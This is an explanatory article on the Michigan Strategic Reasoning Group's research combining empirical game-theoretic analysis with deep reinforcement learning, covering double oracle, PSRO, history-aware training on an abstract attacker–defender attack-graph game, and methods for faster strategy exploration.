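# Deep reinforcement learning and empirical game analysis at Michigan's Strategic Reasoning Group

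## How did the Michigan group join game models to deep reinforcement learning?

The Strategic Reasoning Group, led by Michael Wellman, is a computer science research group at the University of Michigan that studies situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. *Michael Wellman*, a profile page from the university's institute for computational research (MICDE), lists financial markets, information security and sustainable transportation among the group's interests. Such situations are usually too complicated for the equations of textbook game theory, so the group simulates them, builds a small game model from the results and solves that model, a practice it calls empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA). Since the late 2010s, many of the strategies in its models have come from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to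 collect reward. In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) acknowledge a grant from the Effective Altruism Foundation, a nonprofit, and an award from the US National Science Foundation.

### Games too large to write down

In game theory, a strategy specifies what a player does in every situation the player could meet. A neural network that takes in everything a bidder has seen so far and outputs a bid is therefore a single strategy. A player who always uses the same strategy plays a pure strategy, and a player who picks among several at random plays a mixed strategy. A profile is one choice of strategy, pure or mixed, for every player. A player's best response is the strategy that earns the most on average against given opponents. In a Nash equilibrium, every player is playing a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by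 changing strategy alone.

Regret measures how far a profile is from equilibrium. For player $i$ in profile $\sigma$ it is

$$\mathrm{regret}_i(\sigma) = \Big[\max_{t \in S_i} u_i(t, \sigma_{-i})\Big] - u_i(\sigma)$$

where $t$ runs through $S_i$, the set of all strategies open to player $i$, $u_i$ is the player's expected payoff and $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for what everybody else plays. The first term is the most the player could earn against these opponents, and the second is what the player does earn. At a Nash equilibrium the difference is zero for everyone. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, add up the players' regrets to get the regret of a profile. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of the field, take the largest one instead. In a symmetric two-player game where both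 sides play the same strategy, that figure is half the sum.

The maximum in the formula runs over every possible strategy, and for most games of practical interest nobody can list them all. In a series of auctions, for example, a strategy turns the bidder's valuation of the goods and all past results into a bid, and there are unlimited ways to do that. But given one strategy for each player, a simulator can still play the game out and return the payoffs. An analyst can therefore pick a handful of strategies, simulate each combination many times and record the average payoffs in a table. This table is called the empirical game, and the simulated game with all its possible strategies is called the full game.

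In their survey, Wellman and colleagues work through a case with three bidders and three goods sold one after another. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of the value that the next good would add to the goods already won. Three players with three strategies make 27 profiles, but only ten are distinct because the bidders are interchangeable. Wellman and colleagues simulated each of the ten 10,000 times. When all three bidders use 0.3, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who switches alone to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who switches to 0.7 earns 28.9, so the profile in which everyone uses 0.3 has zero regret in the empirical game. Its regret in the full game could still be large. A switch to 0.4, which was not among the original strategies, earns only 50.48, so the equilibrium still holds when that option is added, but a bidder who planned ahead for the later auctions might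 earn more than 51.5.

An empirical game can mislead because its simulator is a simplified model, its payoffs are noisy averages, and its table leaves out strategies. More simulation reduces the noise but doesn't supply the missing strategies. The approach is still workable because an analyst can check an equilibrium without listing every strategy. For each player, the analyst holds the opponents fixed at the small game's equilibrium and searches the full game for the strategy that earns the most against them. If none of these searches finds an improvement, the small game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. If one does, the analyst has found a strategy that the table lacked.

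### Growing the model by best response

The double oracle method repeats that search and adds whatever it finds. McMahan, Gordon and Blum devised it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003) for a robot that must cross a mapped building while an adversary hides sensors along the way. They treated the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The robot's paths are one player's strategies, and the sensor placements are the other's. There are far too many paths to list, but once the probabilities of the sensor placements are fixed, a standard shortest-path algorithm quickly finds the path that is best on average. An "oracle" is any such procedure for finding a best response, and the method uses one for each player.

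Double oracle starts with one arbitrary strategy per side and solves that small game. Each side's oracle then finds a best response, from the full game, to the other side's equilibrium mixture. The algorithm adds both responses to the small game and repeats the process until neither response is new. The responses also give upper and lower bounds on the full game's value, so the algorithm can stop early with a known margin of error. On a grid of 54 by 45 cells with 328 possible sensor placements, double oracle took 8.4 seconds and 47 rounds, while solving the whole game as one linear program took 104.2 seconds. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 placements, double oracle took 18.3 seconds and the linear program took 8,713, though part of that gap arose because the linear program solver was short of memory.

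A three-strategy game from Wang and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. It is zero-sum and symmetric, so both players have the same choices. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | against a1 | against a2 | against a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| a2 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| a3 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose both players start with only a1. The empirical game then has one profile, a1 against a1, in which each player's payoff is 0. In the full game, the payoffs against a1 are 0 for a1, 0.1 for a2 and 3 for a3. The best response is a3, so each player's regret is 3 − 0 = 3 and the summed regret is 6. Double oracle adds a3 for both players. Since a3 beats a1, the equilibrium of the enlarged game is a3 against a3, where each player's payoff is again 0. The payoffs against a3 are −3 for a1, 2 for a2 and 0 for a3. The best response is now a2, so each player's regret is 2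 − 0 = 2 and the summed regret is 4. Once a2 is added for both players, the equilibrium is a2 against a2. Switching to a1 or a3 would give a player −0.1 or −2, so neither player gains by switching and the summed regret is 0.

Adding strategy a2 first would have cut the regret from 6 to 0 in one step. Strategy a2 also beats a1, but only by 0.1, and double oracle added a3 instead because it earned more against the only opponent then in the model.

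In a finite two-player game, the method always reaches an equilibrium because it eventually runs out of strategies to add, but it may have to add nearly all of them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the only equilibrium mixes all three moves, so all three must enter the table. The method can also take many rounds when a small equilibrium exists. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs a family of games in which the number of states grows only in proportion to a parameter $k$ and some equilibrium mixes just two strategies per player. Double oracle can still take at least $2^{k-1}$ rounds on these games, which is more than half a million at $k = 20$. The proof assumes an unlucky starting point and the worst possible choice whenever several equilibria or best responses are available, so it doesn't show how long the method usually takes.

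### From hand-written strategies to learned ones

When the Michigan group began its work on EGTA in the early 2000s, people supplied the strategies. Wellman and colleagues recount that many of the group's studies grew out of the Trading Agent Competition, a series of market games in which research teams entered programs that traded against each other. The group could use an empirical game to see how the entries fared in combination, but not to produce a strategy that no team had thought of.

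Steve Phelps and colleagues took the first step towards automation in 2006, when they used a genetic search to find strategies that did well against the equilibrium of an empirical game. In 2009 Julian Schvartzman and Wellman used reinforcement learning for the same purpose in the continuous double auction, a market where buyers and sellers can post or accept offers at any time. They solved the current empirical game, trained a trader against its equilibrium, added the trader to the game and solved it again. This is the double oracle method, with reinforcement learning used to find the best responses. Their learner predated deep networks and used tile coding, which divides the range of market conditions into overlapping cells and stores learned values for them, much as a table would. It still produced trading strategies that outperformed earlier hand-coded ones.

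Schvartzman and Wellman also doubted that the best response to an equilibrium was always the right strategy to add. They gave the name "strategy exploration problem" to the wider question of which strategies to add, and in what order, so that a small model captures the full game. In 2010, Patrick Jordan, working with both of them, found a simple auction game where adding strategies at random could speed up progress substantially. The survey repeats another of their examples, a symmetric game with four strategies. Played against themselves, strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 3, while strategy 4 earns 4, 6 and 8 against them. If an analyst introduces the strategies in numerical order, each player's regret rises from 4 − 1 = 3 to 6 − 2 = 4 to 8 − 3 = 5, then drops to zero when strategy 4 is added. Double oracle would do very well here, since the best response to strategy 1 is strategy 4, and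 adding it brings regret to zero immediately. The same rule was less direct in the three-strategy game above. Adding a strategy can therefore make a model worse, and no rule for choosing which to add is best in every game.

### The PSRO loop

Deep reinforcement learning made the learner far more capable. In the DeepMind paper *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues combined it with EGTA in a framework they named Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO). "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a strategy. They cited Schvartzman and Wellman's auction work as the line they were following, but they used deep networks instead of tile coding and many more rounds of training. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) describes double oracle as widely used in multi-agent reinforcement learning under the name PSRO.

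A PSRO run begins with one strategy per player, typically one that moves at random. The simulator plays every combination of the current strategies and records the average payoffs in the table of the empirical game. A rule called the meta-strategy solver then uses the table to assign a probability to every strategy of every player. The probabilities for a player's opponents are that player's training target. For each player, reinforcement learning trains a new neural network over many plays of the game, with the opponents' strategies drawn at random from the training target in each play. This training is the computationally expensive step. The trained network joins the player's strategy set, the simulator plays the combinations missing from the table, and the solver runs again on the larger table.

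The opponents do not learn while the new network trains. If all the players learned at once, each would face a changing environment, and many learning algorithms would no longer be guaranteed to converge. Freezing the opponents reduces the task to an ordinary problem for a single learner, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used. The result is only an approximate best response. If training finds no improvement, the empirical game may already contain an equilibrium of the full game, or training may have missed an improvement that exists.

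Filling in the payoff table also takes computation. With $n$ players and $K$ strategies each, the table has $K^n$ cells. Going from ten strategies per player to eleven adds 21 combinations to simulate in a two-player game, and 61,051 in a five-player game with no symmetry to exploit.

Lanctot and colleagues' main conceptual step was to leave the choice of solver open, which makes several older methods versions of the same loop with different rules for choosing opponents. A solver that returns a Nash equilibrium of the empirical game gives double oracle. One that spreads probability evenly over all the strategies so far gives fictitious play, a 1951 method in which each player responds to the record of the others' past play. If each round's new strategy counts as one past play, that record is exactly the even mixture. Putting all the probability on the newest strategy gives self-play, which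 can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper, and then rock returns. Neither fictitious play nor self-play needs the payoff table to choose opponents.

Double oracle does use the table, but Lanctot and colleagues argued that it follows the result too closely. An equilibrium often gives zero probability to most of the strategies in the model, so the new network never trains against them. In a game that has several players or is not zero-sum, there may be many equilibria, and the network learns to play against only one of them. In a two-player zero-sum game, the network is not trained in situations that equilibrium play never reaches, and it may do badly if an opponent's moves lead there. They called this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data but fails on other data. The three-strategy game gives a crude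 example. The first training target contains only a1, and the ideal reply to it, a3, loses by 2 to a2. Fictitious play has broader targets, but it ignores how good the strategies are and may keep producing the same response.

They compromised by giving every strategy in the model some minimum probability. One of their solvers, projected replicator dynamics, borrows a rule from evolutionary biology under which a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. Whenever a share falls below the minimum, the solver moves the mixture to the nearest one in which every share meets it. Weak strategies thus stay in the training target at low probability. Wellman and colleagues add that the method limits how much the target changes between rounds, so a new network is less likely to lose what the last one learned.

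PSRO widened the range of games that the Michigan group could study with EGTA. In the abstract of a University of Oxford lecture, *Game Playing Meets Game Theory* (2020), Wellman argued that learning from simulated play, the method behind champion programs for Go, chess and poker, could extend to any domain that a computer can simulate accurately. By then, the group had also started working on the overfitting problem. In its history-aware training, each new strategy still trained first against the equilibrium, then against the opponents from earlier rounds.

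## Does training against past opponents give more stable strategies?

When the Michigan group first combined double oracle with deep learners, the equilibria sometimes changed erratically from round to round. A strategy could have a high weight in one round's equilibrium, vanish from the next few and then return. A network trained during its absence was trained against opponents that might soon disappear, and never against the one that returned. *Iterated Deep Reinforcement Learning in Games* (Wright, Wang and Wellman, 2019) addressed this with history-aware double-oracle EGTA (HADO-EGTA). Wright's doctoral dissertation, *Stable Profiles in Simulation-Based Games via Reinforcement Learning and Statistics* (2019), describes the experiments in detail.

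### The attack-graph game

The test bed was a game between an attacker breaking into a computer system and a defender trying to stop the intrusion. An attack graph maps the possible routes. Each node is a capability the attacker could gain, such as permission to log in to a server, and each edge is a weakness that leads from one capability to another, such as a guessable password. A few nodes are goals, such as full control of a server.

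The game lasts ten steps, and both sides move at the same time in each step. The attacker picks nodes and edges to attack. Each attempt reduces the attacker's payoff and has a fixed probability of success. The defender picks nodes to defend, which reduces its own payoff, and the attacker loses or fails to gain any node the defender picks. For every goal node the attacker holds at the end of a step, the attacker receives a reward and the defender receives a penalty. The attacker knows which nodes it holds. The defender sees only alerts, which go off with a probability above 0.8 at a node the attacker holds and below 0.2 at any other node.

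Wright used two graphs. The first, s29, has 29 nodes in three layers, 89 edges and seven goals worth 15 to 45 points each. The second, r30, has 30 nodes, 100 randomly placed edges and six goals worth 10 to 20 points each. Nguyen and colleagues had already studied the game with hand-written strategies, some of which keep a running estimate of what the attacker controls.

The defender may protect any set of nodes, so in s29 it has $2^{29}$ choices, or about 537 million, at every step. This study uses deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of every possible action and usually take the one with the highest estimate. They can't handle that many actions, so Wright had the network build its move one item at a time. On each call, the network either adds one node to the set or passes, so it needs only 30 outputs (29 nodes and a pass). After a pass, the defender protects the whole set at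 once. Choosing a node that is already in the set counts as a pass. Once the set has at least one node, the program also forces a pass with probability 0.1 at each further call, so training favours adding the most valuable nodes first. The attacker's network works in the same way and has 103 outputs in s29.

### Plain and history-aware training

The plain method in the comparison uses PSRO with a Nash equilibrium as the training target, but makes two changes. It starts with 50 hand-written defender strategies and eight attacker strategies instead of random ones, and it adds a new network only if it earns more against the current equilibrium than the player's equilibrium strategy does. In each round, the attacker's and defender's networks each train for 700,000 steps (1,000,000 for the defender in r30). The run ends after a round in which neither side finds an improvement.

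HADO-EGTA changes only the way a round produces its new strategy. For the attacker, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train a network against the defender's current equilibrium strategy, exactly as in the plain method, and save a copy.
2. Train it for another 400,000 steps against a mixture of the defender's equilibrium strategies from all rounds so far, with less weight on older ones. Save a copy after one third, two thirds and all of these steps.
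3. Estimate the payoff of each of the four copies against the current equilibrium strategy and against the mixture.
4. Discard any copy that doesn't improve on the current equilibrium payoff. From the rest, add the copy with the best weighted average of the two payoffs. If no copy is left, add nothing.

In symbols, the strategy that player $i$ adds in round $t$ is

$$\delta_{i,t} = \arg\max_{s}\ \alpha\, u_i(s, \sigma_{-i,t-1}) + (1-\alpha)\, u_i(s, \bar{\sigma}_{-i}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i(s, \sigma_{-i,t-1}) > u_i(\sigma_{t-1})$$

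where $s$ runs through the saved copies, $\sigma_{t-1}$ is the current equilibrium and $\bar{\sigma}_{-i}$ is the mixture of the opponent's equilibrium strategies:

$$\bar{\sigma}_{-i} = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^{\,t-1-k}\, \sigma_{-i,k}}{\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^{\,t-1-k}}$$

Wright set the decay $\gamma$ to 0.7 and the weight $\alpha$ to 2/7. If there have been three equilibria so far, their raw weights, newest first, are 1, 0.7 and 0.49. Dividing by their sum, 2.19, gives shares of about 0.46, 0.32 and 0.22. The newest is the current equilibrium, so it counts in both terms of the objective, with a total weight of 2/7 + 5/7 × 0.46, or about 0.61. Over more rounds, the current equilibrium's share of the mixture falls towards 0.3 and its total weight towards one half.

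With a decay close to 0, the mixture is almost entirely the current equilibrium, as in double oracle. With a decay of 1, all past equilibria count equally, which resembles fictitious play. Projected replicator dynamics gives even weak strategies a minimum probability, but in HADO-EGTA a strategy that no equilibrium has used never enters the mixture, and a strong new strategy can immediately make up most of the equilibrium. The condition in step 4 matters because a network that does well only against old opponents would not improve on the current equilibrium.

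### Results from ten runs

Wright ran the plain method three times and HADO-EGTA twice on each graph. Nine of the ten runs converged, after 21 to 70 rounds, and the other had reached 82 rounds without converging. Deep Q-networks improved on the hand-written strategies. In one plain run on r30, the attacker's first network scored 73 points more than the attacker's strategy in the equilibrium of the hand-written strategies. Some of the more sophisticated hand-written strategies stayed in later equilibria, but with less weight than the learned ones.

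Every converged run ended because the learner found no improvement for either player, so convergence alone doesn't show which method is better. For each graph, Wright therefore pooled the strategies from all the runs, along with the hand-written ones, into one empirical game, the combined game. It had 179 attacker strategies and 333 defender strategies for s29, and 109 and 182 for r30. Wright then measured each learned strategy's regret as the amount a player would lose by switching to it from the combined game's equilibrium while the opponent kept its equilibrium strategy.

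By this measure, HADO-EGTA did better on both graphs and for both players. Almost all of its runs had a lower mean regret than any plain run in the same game and role. Wright gives the improvement as "roughly a factor of 0.25 to 0.5", without specifying whether that is the share of regret removed or left. Differences in run length are unlikely to explain the result. A longer run could have an advantage, because the means cover every strategy a run added and later strategies tend to be better. But the round-by-round figures show that both methods started at about the same regret, and that HADO-EGTA's fell faster in the early rounds and stayed lower late in training.

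Wright also held a tournament between the final equilibrium strategies of the converged runs. Each pairing set one history-aware run against one plain run and made eight payoff comparisons. Four tested which run's strategy earned more against the same opponent, and four tested which left the same opponent with less. HADO-EGTA won clearly, meaning it led in all eight comparisons, in two of four pairings on s29 and one of six on r30. (The dissertation gives a total of eight pairings, but the results it lists make ten.) In the other pairings it led in 4 and 6 of the eight comparisons on s29, and in 3, 5, 6, 7 and 7 on r30. The plain method had no clear wins and led in only one pairing. HADO-EGTA led in 62 of the 80 comparisons, but these are far from independent, since they come from four history-aware runs and five plain ones. Wright calls the tournament "modest evidence".

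The equilibria during HADO-EGTA training also tended to mix fewer strategies. On r30, the defender's equilibrium strategy mixed an average of 4.29 strategies, compared with 5.53 for the plain method. Wright suggests that networks trained against a range of opponents can exploit weak strategies and so keep them out of the equilibrium. That would fit the method's purpose, but a smaller mixture is not necessarily more stable, and its size doesn't show how often strategies leave the equilibrium and return, which was the original problem.

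HADO-EGTA was also slower. A round took 21 to 51 hours, compared with 21 to 32 for the plain method, and runs tended to need more rounds. Wright estimated that a plain run of 20 to 30 rounds would take 25 to 40 days and that a HADO-EGTA run would take about 30% longer. The experiments compared whole runs, so they don't show which method gives better strategies for the same computing time.

### Possible causes of the improvement

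Besides training against old opponents, HADO-EGTA gave most networks 57% more training steps than the plain method did (40% more for the defender on r30). It also chose among four saved copies of each network, while the plain method always used the network from the end of training. Either difference might have produced better strategies even without the old opponents. An ablation study, which removes one feature at a time, could separate the causes, but Wright judged that the extra runs would take too much computation and looked for clues in the runs already completed.

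To assess the effect of extra training, Wright measured how much the plain method's networks improved over the last tenth of their training. The average gain was 3.6 points on s29 and 0.5 on r30, and the finished network beat the earlier one in only 64% and 57% of rounds, respectively. These small gains make it less likely that extra steps alone explain the result. But the last tenth was only 70,000 to 100,000 steps, while HADO-EGTA added 400,000. HADO-EGTA also raised the share of random exploratory moves from 3% to 30% at the start of the second stage, so that stage was more than a continuation of the first. Wright acknowledges that a different learning-rate schedule might have made late training more productive.

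Choosing among saved copies also seems to have had a limited effect. On average, the plain method's final network scored 8.66 points below its best score during training on s29, and 3.37 below on r30. These gaps are probably overestimates, because the highest of several noisy estimates is often high by chance. HADO-EGTA kept the last of its four copies 63% of the time on s29 and 55% on r30. Against the current opponent, the copy it selected beat the last one by an average of 4.61 points on s29 and 1.51 on r30.

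Wright concludes by elimination that training against earlier opponents largely accounts for the improvement, but the argument leaves gaps. The checks look at extra training and copy selection separately, although the two could have worked together. They also measure payoffs against the current opponent, while the improvement is in regret against the combined game's equilibrium. The most informative of the ablations Wright proposes would run HADO-EGTA with a decay near 0, which would keep the extra steps and the saved copies but remove the old opponents. *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2023) returned to attack graphs with a 100-node game but compared other methods.

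Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, cite history-aware training as a remedy for overfitting, but they use history in the meta-strategy solver rather than in training. Their solver adjusts strategy weights gradually, so each new strategy needs a starting weight. They give it the weight it would have built up if it had been available from the beginning, which they calculate from its payoff against the opponent's average past play.

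They tested this in Leduc poker, a simplified two-player game small enough for a computer to find exact best responses. With exact responses, using the full history gave a lower average regret than ignoring it. When they made the responses imperfect by replacing the chosen action with a random one 10% of the time, the full history did worse than no history, and a heavily discounted history did best. They attribute this to the influence of early, noisy responses. Deep Q-networks are also imperfect, so the result is a reason to limit the weight of old opponents, as Wright's decay does. The comparison is only an analogy, though, because their discount shrinks the whole history evenly instead of favouring recent rounds.

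### The combined game as a yardstick

Wang and colleagues, including two of the 2019 study's three authors, later examined the evaluation method behind that study's main result. Their paper on evaluating strategy exploration cites the attack-graph study as an example of evaluation with generated strategies. They tested the combined game in Leduc poker, where they could calculate the true regret. They ran double oracle, fictitious play and projected replicator dynamics three times each, with 150 strategies per run, and pooled the strategies into a combined game with 1,350 per player.

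A profile's regret in the combined game cannot exceed its regret in the full game, because the combined game offers fewer strategies to switch to. The gap between the two differed across methods, enough to change their ranking. Fictitious play had the higher regret in the full game but the lower regret in the combined game. Wang and colleagues suggest that its strategies were harder for the other methods' strategies to exploit because they had trained against an even mixture of opponents. The combined game lacked the strategies that could have exploited them.

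This doesn't overturn the 2019 comparison, partly because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues measured what a player could gain by leaving a run's equilibrium for any strategy in the pool, while Wright measured what a player would lose by using a learned strategy against the pool's equilibrium. But Wright's measure also depends on the pool. If all ten runs missed an important strategy, the combined game's equilibrium could be far from any equilibrium of the full game, and the attack-graph game is too large to check for this. The measure may also favour HADO-EGTA, because it trains against a broader range of opponents than plain double oracle, much as fictitious play does. The tournament doesn't use the combined game's equilibrium, but its opponents come from the same runs. The 2019 evidence therefore supports only the claim that history-aware strategies did better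 against the opponents these runs produced, and it is still unknown whether they are more stable in the full game.

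## What makes the search for new strategies faster?

HADO-EGTA adds extra training for every new strategy, which lengthened runs on the attack-graph game that already took weeks. The Michigan group also looked for ways to get a good model with less computation. A run needs fewer rounds if each new strategy improves the model more, and each round takes less computation if the networks train for fewer steps or the payoff table needs fewer simulations.

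### Stopping short of equilibrium

Wang and Wellman changed the training target. Their meta-strategy solver, regularised replicator dynamics (RRD), searches for an equilibrium of the empirical game but deliberately stops early. The search begins with an even mixture of each player's strategies. At every step it moves probability towards the strategies that earn more than the current mixture:

$$\sigma_i(s) \leftarrow \sigma_i(s) + \alpha\,\sigma_i(s)\,\big[u_i(s,\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\big]$$

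Here $\alpha$ is the step size, which was 0.001 in the poker experiments. If the new numbers are not valid probabilities, the solver replaces them with the nearest valid mixture. It returns the current profile once the profile's regret in the empirical game falls to a threshold $\lambda$. This check takes little computation because it needs only payoffs already in the table. The search doesn't always converge, so the solver stops after a maximum number of steps and returns the lowest-regret profile it has found.

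The threshold determines where the target falls between the targets of two older methods. With a very high threshold, the search stops immediately and the target is the even mixture used in fictitious play. With a threshold of zero, the search continues to an equilibrium if it can reach one, and that equilibrium is the target, as in double oracle.

In the three-strategy game from the first section, suppose the model contains a1 and a3 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If both players use a3 with probability $p$ and a1 otherwise, a3 earns $3(1-p)$ against this mixture, a1 earns $-3p$, and the mixture earns 0 against itself. Each player's regret in the empirical game is therefore $3(1-p)$, and the sum is $6(1-p)$. The sum starts at 3 when $p$ is 1/2 and falls to 0.5 when $p$ is 11/12, after about 800 steps of size 0.001. The mixture at that point is the target. In the full game, the best response to it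 is a2, which earns 0.1 × 1/12 + 2 × 11/12, or about 1.84. Summed over both players, the target's full-game regret is about 3.68, compared with 4 for the exact equilibrium of the empirical game, a3 against a3.

RRD and double oracle would both add a2 here, so the lower regret makes no practical difference. Stopping early helps when it changes the best response, as Wang and Wellman showed by constructing a game with 1,000 strategies. Both players start with strategy 1, and the best response to it is strategy 2. In the resulting two-strategy model, both players play strategy 2 at equilibrium. Against strategy 2, strategy 3 earns 0.2 and strategy 1000 earns 0.199, so double oracle adds strategy 3. It continues adding one strategy at a time until it reaches the full game's equilibrium at strategy 1000. But against an even mixture of strategies 1 and 2, strategy 3 earns 0.1 and strategy 1000 earns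 0.102, so a single best response to the mixture reaches the equilibrium. The mixture's summed regret in the two-strategy model is 0.0555, and RRD would return the mixture at any regret threshold above that. Fictitious play would also respond to this mixture, so the example supports broader targets in general rather than RRD in particular.

RRD has a weaker guarantee than double oracle. If best responses are exact and the search can reach the threshold, RRD ends with a model containing a profile whose full-game regret is at most $\lambda$, while double oracle ends with an exact equilibrium. Wang and Wellman argue that this matters little when the budget runs out long before either method finishes, and that an analyst can switch to double oracle late in a run.

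### How RRD performed

In two-player Leduc poker, Wang and Wellman ran the whole PSRO loop with deep Q-networks. RRD reached low regret faster than double oracle, fictitious play and projected replicator dynamics, previously the best known solver for this game. Every regret threshold they tried, up to 0.6, beat double oracle. The best was 0.35, with worse results on either side. Stopping after a fixed number of steps worked less well, because the number of steps needed to reach a given regret changed during the run and was highest in the middle. RRD also improved faster than double oracle and projected replicator dynamics when they judged all the models by one common measure.

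The comparison with projected replicator dynamics may be biased in RRD's favor. Wang and Wellman chose RRD's threshold based on its results on Leduc poker itself. They set the minimum probability in projected replicator dynamics to $10^{-10}$, which is too low for weak strategies to have any real effect on training.

The other two-player tests covered more kinds of games but were narrower in other ways:

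- **Board games.** RRD converged faster than double oracle and fictitious play in models of Hex, Connect Four, misère tic-tac-toe (where completing a line loses) and Go on a small board. Other researchers had already reduced these games to payoff tables, so best responses were exact and involved no learning.
- **Attack graph.** For a graph with 100 nodes, Wang and Wellman trained 125 varied deep Q-network strategies in advance and let each solver choose among them. Over five random starting points, RRD converged faster than double oracle and fictitious play, and its results varied less than double oracle's and fictitious play's. The test shows how well RRD picks from a fixed set, but not how it would fare if each choice required new training.
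- **Bargaining.** Two players had up to ten rounds to divide three items, and each round of delay reduced the value of a deal by 10%. The measure was social welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs. RRD's models gave higher average welfare than those of four other solvers, whichever of five methods Wang and Wellman used to pick a profile from the model. There were only five runs per solver, and RRD's standard deviations ranged from 0.60 to 1.40 in a game where all the items together are worth 10 to each player. High welfare also doesn't imply low regret.

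### Why early stopping might help

Wang and Wellman argue that the search is faster because targets with lower full-game regret produce more useful responses. In the empirical game, an RRD target has higher regret than the exact equilibrium, which has zero regret. In Leduc poker, however, the RRD target had much lower regret in the full game throughout the run. The same was true when they built the models with double oracle and applied RRD only for comparison. This correlation doesn't prove that low regret makes a target useful.

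Low regret alone does not make a profile a good target. Wang and Wellman tried targeting the profile in the model with the lowest full-game regret, in games small enough to compute it. This was slightly faster than double oracle from three of four starting points in Kuhn poker, a game even simpler than Leduc, but it could be slower in Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields. Their explanation is that the lowest-regret profile may hardly change when a strategy is added, so the next round produces a similar response. In the 1,000-strategy game, for example, this profile stays close to strategy 1 against strategy 1, and the search stalls.

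A later result fits this account. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Anytime PSRO, which trains against an estimate of the lowest-regret mixture. They compared it with PSRO using equilibrium targets in 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, by estimating the lowest average regret per player that each method's strategies could achieve. After 38.4 million training steps, this was 0.223 for Anytime PSRO and 0.411 for PSRO with equilibrium targets. After 153.6 million steps, the two were nearly equal, at 0.191 and 0.193.

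### Fewer simulations and shorter training

Because the payoff table grows so fast with the number of players, Wang and Wellman also devised backward profile search, which finds an equilibrium of the model without simulating every combination:

1. Start with a small game that contains only each player's newest strategy, because new strategies are the most likely to appear in an equilibrium.
2. Solve the small game, and simulate what each player would earn by switching to any other strategy in the model.
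3. If a switch pays, add the most profitable one for each player, simulate the missing combinations and return to step 2.
4. If no switch pays, the small game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the whole model.

RRD then runs on the strategies that this equilibrium uses, since all their payoffs are known. If the equilibrium uses only one strategy per player, RRD has nothing to mix and the target is the same as in double oracle. RRD still improved learning in three-player Leduc poker. By round 50, the search had simulated 112,290 of the table's 125,000 profiles, about 10% fewer than the full table, which avoided 12.7 million plays at 1,000 plays per profile. Earlier EGTA studies avoided considerably more simulation in games with more than three players.

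Much of the training in PSRO is repetitive because each new network starts from scratch, even though it often trains against some of the same opponents as earlier networks. The network also can't observe which opponent it has drawn from the mixture, which makes its rewards noisier. In *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021) proposed two versions of PSRO in which each network trains against only one opponent strategy.

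Mixed-Oracles, which works only for two players, trains a network against the opponent's newest strategy and keeps it in a library. To respond to a mixture, it combines the networks in the library instead of training another. Each is a deep Q-network trained against one opponent strategy $\pi$. Mixed-Oracles averages their estimates for action $a$ after observation $o$, using the probabilities in the target $\sigma$:

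$$Q(o, a \mid \sigma) = \sum_{\pi} \sigma(\pi)\, Q(o, a \mid \pi)$$

The new strategy takes the action with the highest weighted average. It is only an approximate best response, partly because the weights stay fixed even when the opponent's moves reveal which strategy the opponent is using.

Mixed-Opponents applies the same averaging to the opponent's networks to create a single new opponent to train against. This changes which opponent the learner learns to beat, as well as how much computation training takes. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the opponent has one network that plays rock and another that plays paper, and the equilibrium mixes them evenly. The best response to the mixture is paper. But if the rock network assigns paper a very low value, the paper network assigns rock a very low value, and both assign scissors a fairly high one, the averaged opponent plays scissors. The learner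 then adds rock instead of paper.

Smith and colleagues tested both methods in Leduc poker and in Gathering, a game in which players compete for apples that grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. They measured regret against each run's own strategies and a fixed set from separate PSRO runs. On a small Gathering map, Mixed-Oracles converged in about half as many rounds as PSRO, with a quarter of the training steps and about 30% less regret. Mixed-Opponents had 50% less regret than PSRO after 25 rounds of Gathering and kept improving while PSRO stalled. With three players, it matched PSRO in half the time. In Leduc poker, both methods found solutions comparable to PSRO's with far less training.

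These comparisons used different learning settings, including training lengths, for single opponents and for mixtures, so the settings could explain part of the saving. Smith and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the small Gathering map with the same settings for every method. Both new methods still used fewer steps than PSRO and did at least as well.

In *Co-Learning Empirical Games & World Models*, Smith and Wellman (2024) reduced the need for real play by training a second network to predict the game's next observations and rewards. They then trained new strategies partly on its predictions. In an apple-harvesting game, their method reached zero regret in the combined game after 3.2 million stretches of real play, while PSRO's lowest regret within 20 million was 5.45.

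### Keeping the order of moves

A payoff table treats each strategy as a single choice for the whole game, so it leaves out the order of moves. Konicki and colleagues represented the empirical game as a tree. Each branch stands for a trained network that makes a player's moves until that player's next decision point, so players can change networks mid-game depending on what has happened. Adding every new network at every decision point would have produced 3,000 to 4,000 decision points after five rounds. Their method adds each new network at a fixed number $M$ of decision points per player, chosen at random with a preference for those where the network raises the expected payoff most.

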